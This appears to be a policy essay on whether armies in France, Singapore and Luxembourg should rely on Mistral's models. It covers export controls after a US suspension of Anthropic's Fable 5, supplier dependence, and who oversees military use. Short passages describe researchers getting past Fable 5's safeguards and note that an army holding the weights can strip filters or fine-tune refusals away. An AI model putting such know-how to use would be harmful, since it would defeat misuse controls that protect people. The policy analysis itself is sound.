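The best recent argument for holding the weights comes from Anthropic, one of Mistral's American competitors. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for cyber defence.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers, including Americans.

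The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested the method and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) rounded the length down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, but customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June.

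This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mensch called it "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about" in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*

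For an army, how quickly the order took effect matters more than the 19 days it lasted, though a battle can be lost in that time. A headquarters that relied on Fable 5 for planning would have lost access within hours.

However, the case is a stronger argument for holding the weights than for buying from a European company. An open American or Chinese model on the army's own server would also have kept working. Anthropic's other models remained available, so a customer whose software could switch models lost some quality but still had a working service.

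### What does the army still depend on?

The army needs someone to supply newer models. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025 and Large 4 in October 2026, so an army cut off from updates would be a generation behind in about ten months. Its model would translate as well as before, but its opponents might have a better one. The army would also need security fixes for the software around the model.

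How long a customer can run a delivered system without outside help depends on its engineers. France's AMIAD and Singapore's DSO could probably maintain a system for years and replace parts of it. Luxembourg's small army is likely to need Mistral or another contractor much sooner.

Buying from Mistral protects Singapore from an American order like the one that restricted Fable 5, but it also makes Singapore dependent on the French government, because Mistral's exports are subject to European and French controls. France could in principle refuse a licence for an update, though it has no obvious reason to do so.

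All three customers depend on American chips. Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, told Nolan that the company wanted to find other chipmakers, but all the new computing capacity he described uses Nvidia hardware, and Mistral has no plans to make its own chips soon. Mistral's cloud service was to start with 18,000 Nvidia processors, according to Lautier in *Macron, meilleur VRP de Mistral ?* If the United States stopped exporting chips, the processors already in a ministry's server room would keep working, but Mistral would struggle to train new models.

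Mensch accepts that Europe needs foreign suppliers. He asked the deputies whether it could do without them and answered the question himself, "évidemment non" (obviously not). He wants Europe to have bargaining power with those suppliers. A country that makes and exports part of the technology can withhold its own exports if a supplier threatens to cut it off.

### Could foreign shareholders take control?

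Mistral has many foreign investors, but no published figure suggests that one of them controls it. Mensch told the deputies in May that venture capital firms held less than 30 percent of the shares. He implied that these firms were American and said he would gladly have taken European investors if there had been any.

The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, which would have bought roughly 11 percent of the company at a valuation of about €12 billion. The funding round that Samsung led a year later brought in European, Asian and American money, according to 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026). The French government has an indirect stake, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026).

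A sale of the whole company would be a bigger threat. In 2025, reports of talks with Apple so alarmed the French government that the presidential palace and the embassy in Washington asked Mistral if the reports were true. Mistral replied that there had been no talks "at the highest level", according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон издигна водещият европейски конкурент на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian version of a Politico investigation from September 2026.

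French law already requires government approval before a foreign buyer takes control of a French company in sensitive fields such as defence. A parliamentary report in July 2026 proposed adding a "golden share", a special stake that would give the state a say over any sale of Mistral. Lautier stresses that this is only a proposal. Mensch told the deputies that the company's mission was to stay independent and eventually go public.

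A hostile owner of Mistral could not take back the weights, but it could raise the price of the next contract, move the best engineers to other work or stop developing military products.

### The price of a European supplier

The main drawback of choosing Mistral is that its models are weaker than the best American ones. On some benchmarks, Large 3 performed close to the level OpenAI's models had reached a year and a half earlier, according to Nolan. Large 4 has narrowed the gap. It competes with Chinese open models on several tasks but is still weaker than the best American systems, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026).

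Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan that the leading laboratories keep finding ways to train models faster, even on the same hardware. He thinks companies like Mistral can catch up, but staying at the front requires a lot of computing power to test new ideas quickly and repeatedly.

Some civilian customers have decided that the gap is too wide. The Berlin-based search engine Ecosia left Mistral for Chinese models, according to Atlantico's *Mistral, Ecosia et la souveraineté numérique européenne, une fracture franco-allemande exposée* (2026). An army has stronger reasons to accept a weaker model, because it can't replace a lost supplier as easily as a search company, which can sign up with another the same day.

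Mistral argues that most business work does not need the most capable models. That is probably true of an army's translations and summaries, but not of cyber defence, where the attacker may have the best model available. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos. This is limited evidence that they could find new ones, because a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced it. Anthropic reported that even its small Haiku model could reproduce the attack code from the Amazon report. A fair test would give both companies' models software with unpublished flaws.

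A state that backs one national company takes on that company's business risk. Germany's Aleph Alpha was once Europe's other main hope for language models, but it moved away from developing its own. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that just having a European model was not enough of a business. If Mistral did the same, France would have no comparable domestic supplier.

The best protection is to make models easy to replace. The June cut has already pushed companies towards software that can switch between models, according to Nolan. An army could do the same on its closed network by keeping a second open model installed and testing it on the same tasks. That would take some memory and staff time, but it would protect the army from a bad update as well as a lost supplier.

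### Does Mistral depend on President Macron?

In an investigation citing about a dozen officials and people in the French technology industry, Politico attributed much of Mistral's rise to the company's privileged relationship with President Emmanuel Macron. Mistral declined to answer Politico's questions.

When Mistral and Nvidia announced their partnership in Paris in June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage that he had told Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies, and that Macron had offered to call them. By the time the deal became official, BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales had expressed interest, according to 24 Chasa.

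Politico also reported that Cédric O, a former digital minister under Macron, joined Mistral's founding team as an adviser. In 2023 he lobbied for looser rules in the EU's AI Act, and some lawmakers accused him of a conflict of interest. France's transparency authority found no problem with his move to the private sector, and he has since given up his formal role, according to Nolan.

Macron leaves office in spring 2027. Mensch denied in November that Mistral was the president's "personal project", though he called Macron's support very useful and compared it to how the American president promotes American technology. He said he had met most of the candidates to succeed Macron, according to Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026). Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, called for faster support for Mistral after the June cut. Mistral therefore seems unlikely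 to lose its French military business just because a new president takes office.

The relationship is a bigger problem for quality control. An official may hesitate to report that a supplier's product failed a test if a president has telephoned companies on that supplier's behalf. Lautier, who supports state backing for Mistral, similarly writes that people must be able to judge its contracts and results without seeming to attack France.

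### Who decides what the army does with the models?

Mistral leaves decisions about how its systems are used to the army. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mensch told AFP. He accepts responsibility for choosing the company's customers and telling them how reliable its tools are. He told the deputies that, unlike some competitors, Mistral claims no right to review how the armed forces ministry uses its products.

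His reason is that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for what its army does. He also argues that soldiers know the dangers of their work better than engineers in Paris, and that if a company could forbid a use the law allows, a few unelected executives would be setting defence policy.

Unlike Mistral, Anthropic tried to stop the American government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A ministry that read the ruling would probably find Mistral's promise not to interfere attractive.

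The best objection to Mistral's position is that voters cannot hold a government to account for uses they never hear about. Military secrecy hides most of what the three armies do with the software, while Mistral at least knows what it built and where it tends to fail. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, responsibility also does not pass entirely to the customer. Companies should try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to their products, whether or not the state meets its own obligations.

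The democratic argument is also weaker for Singapore, which holds elections but has been governed by the same party since 1959. A government that Mistral trusts today may also lose office during a contract, and its successor would keep the model weights.

Mensch could reply that secrecy is a matter for parliaments and courts, which can demand documents that a company has no right to publish. He could add that a supplier with a veto might use it in the middle of an operation because of a news report that turned out to be wrong.

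That reply is a convincing argument against a remote veto, but a much weaker one against conditions agreed before delivery. A ministry and Mistral could write down which uses the product has passed tests for, who must approve new uses and when Mistral may stop providing updates. The elected government would still decide, because it would have signed the terms. Mensch has already accepted the principle by saying that Mistral chooses its customers, but he did not explain to AFP or the deputies how it chooses them.

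### Could Mistral supervise its customers if it wanted to?

A company that hosts its own models can monitor how customers use them. Anthropic, for example, uses smaller AI systems to examine requests to Fable 5 and block those that look like cyberattacks. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. If it finds an abuser, it can close the account.

Mistral cannot screen requests made on an isolated military network, because they never reach the company. It could deliver a filter with the model, but an army that controls the server could remove it. Training the model to refuse certain requests would not help much, since an army with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. A contract could forbid some uses, but Mistral would learn of a breach only if its engineers saw it on site, a soldier told someone, or the army asked for help with the forbidden use.

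The arrangement that protects an army from being cut off by a foreign party therefore also protects it from supervision. Mistral would keep some influence through updates, engineers and contract renewals. That influence might discourage prolonged misuse if Mistral knew about it, but it could not stop a single unlawful strike.

### Which rules apply?

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires a licence to export listed goods, software and technology outside the EU. Most transfers within the EU don't need a licence, so the regulation affects sales to Singapore more than sales to Luxembourg. Authorities can also require a licence for unlisted items in some cases, such as military use in a country under an arms embargo, but none of the three customers is under an embargo. The regulation largely exempts software and technology in the public domain, which probably includes the weights Mistral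 publishes.

A model made specially for military use could instead count as military equipment, and would then need a French licence even if the customer were in Luxembourg. Both sets of rules mainly concern who receives a product and do little to govern how an approved customer uses it from day to day.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply if the police or a civilian ministry starts using the same software. The exclusion covers systems but not the general-purpose models they are built on, so Mistral must still meet the act's requirements for models it sells across the EU, including publishing a summary of the training data, even if an army is among the buyers.

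In 2019 France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said the country would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation and attack without any assessment by commanders. But it accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set their targets and limits and remain responsible.

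The policy permits a wide range of systems. An interceptor drone that a person launches against other drones fits the accepted category, and Pendragon's robots probably could too. An agent that drafts a plan is not a weapon, so the policy hardly applies to the most likely uses of Mistral's software.

Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires France and Luxembourg to review whether new weapons are lawful. Singapore has not joined that protocol.

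Singapore's defence ministry adopted preliminary principles in 2021 that call for AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. The ministry explains the first principle as making both developers and users responsible for the outcomes of AI systems. This is in tension with Mensch's statement that how the systems are used is not his company's business, although the ministry does not say what a developer would have to do after delivery.

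Luxembourg has no list of red lines for weapons made there, according to its defence minister. It follows NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI, which require people to remain accountable and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. France, as a NATO member, has accepted the same principles. France, Singapore and Luxembourg have also endorsed a non-binding American declaration on military AI from 2023.

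In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but they left open whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

### What could an outsider check?

Outsiders can read nearly all of these rules, but they can see very little of how the three states apply them to Mistral's software.

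| Rule | What the public can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use regulation | The list of controlled items | Individual licences and their conditions |
| French arms export rules | Yearly totals by country and type of equipment | The model and its intended use |
| EU AI Act | Mistral's summary of its training data | Any system used only by an army |
| French policy on autonomous weapons | The ethics committee's opinion | The limits set on a weapon in service |
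| Article 36 reviews | Whether a state has joined the protocol | The findings on a particular weapon |
| Singapore's and NATO's principles | The wording | Test results and exceptions |

The AI Act offers the most direct check on Mistral itself, because a researcher can compare the company's summary of its training data with what the law requires. But that summary does not show whether an army later added secret documents or connected the model to a drone.

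The best evidence of how an army used a model would be the logs on the army's own servers. A parliamentary inquiry or a court with a reason to ask for them could do so, though secrecy rules might limit what it received. Mistral could not supply copies from a closed network, because it would never have had any.
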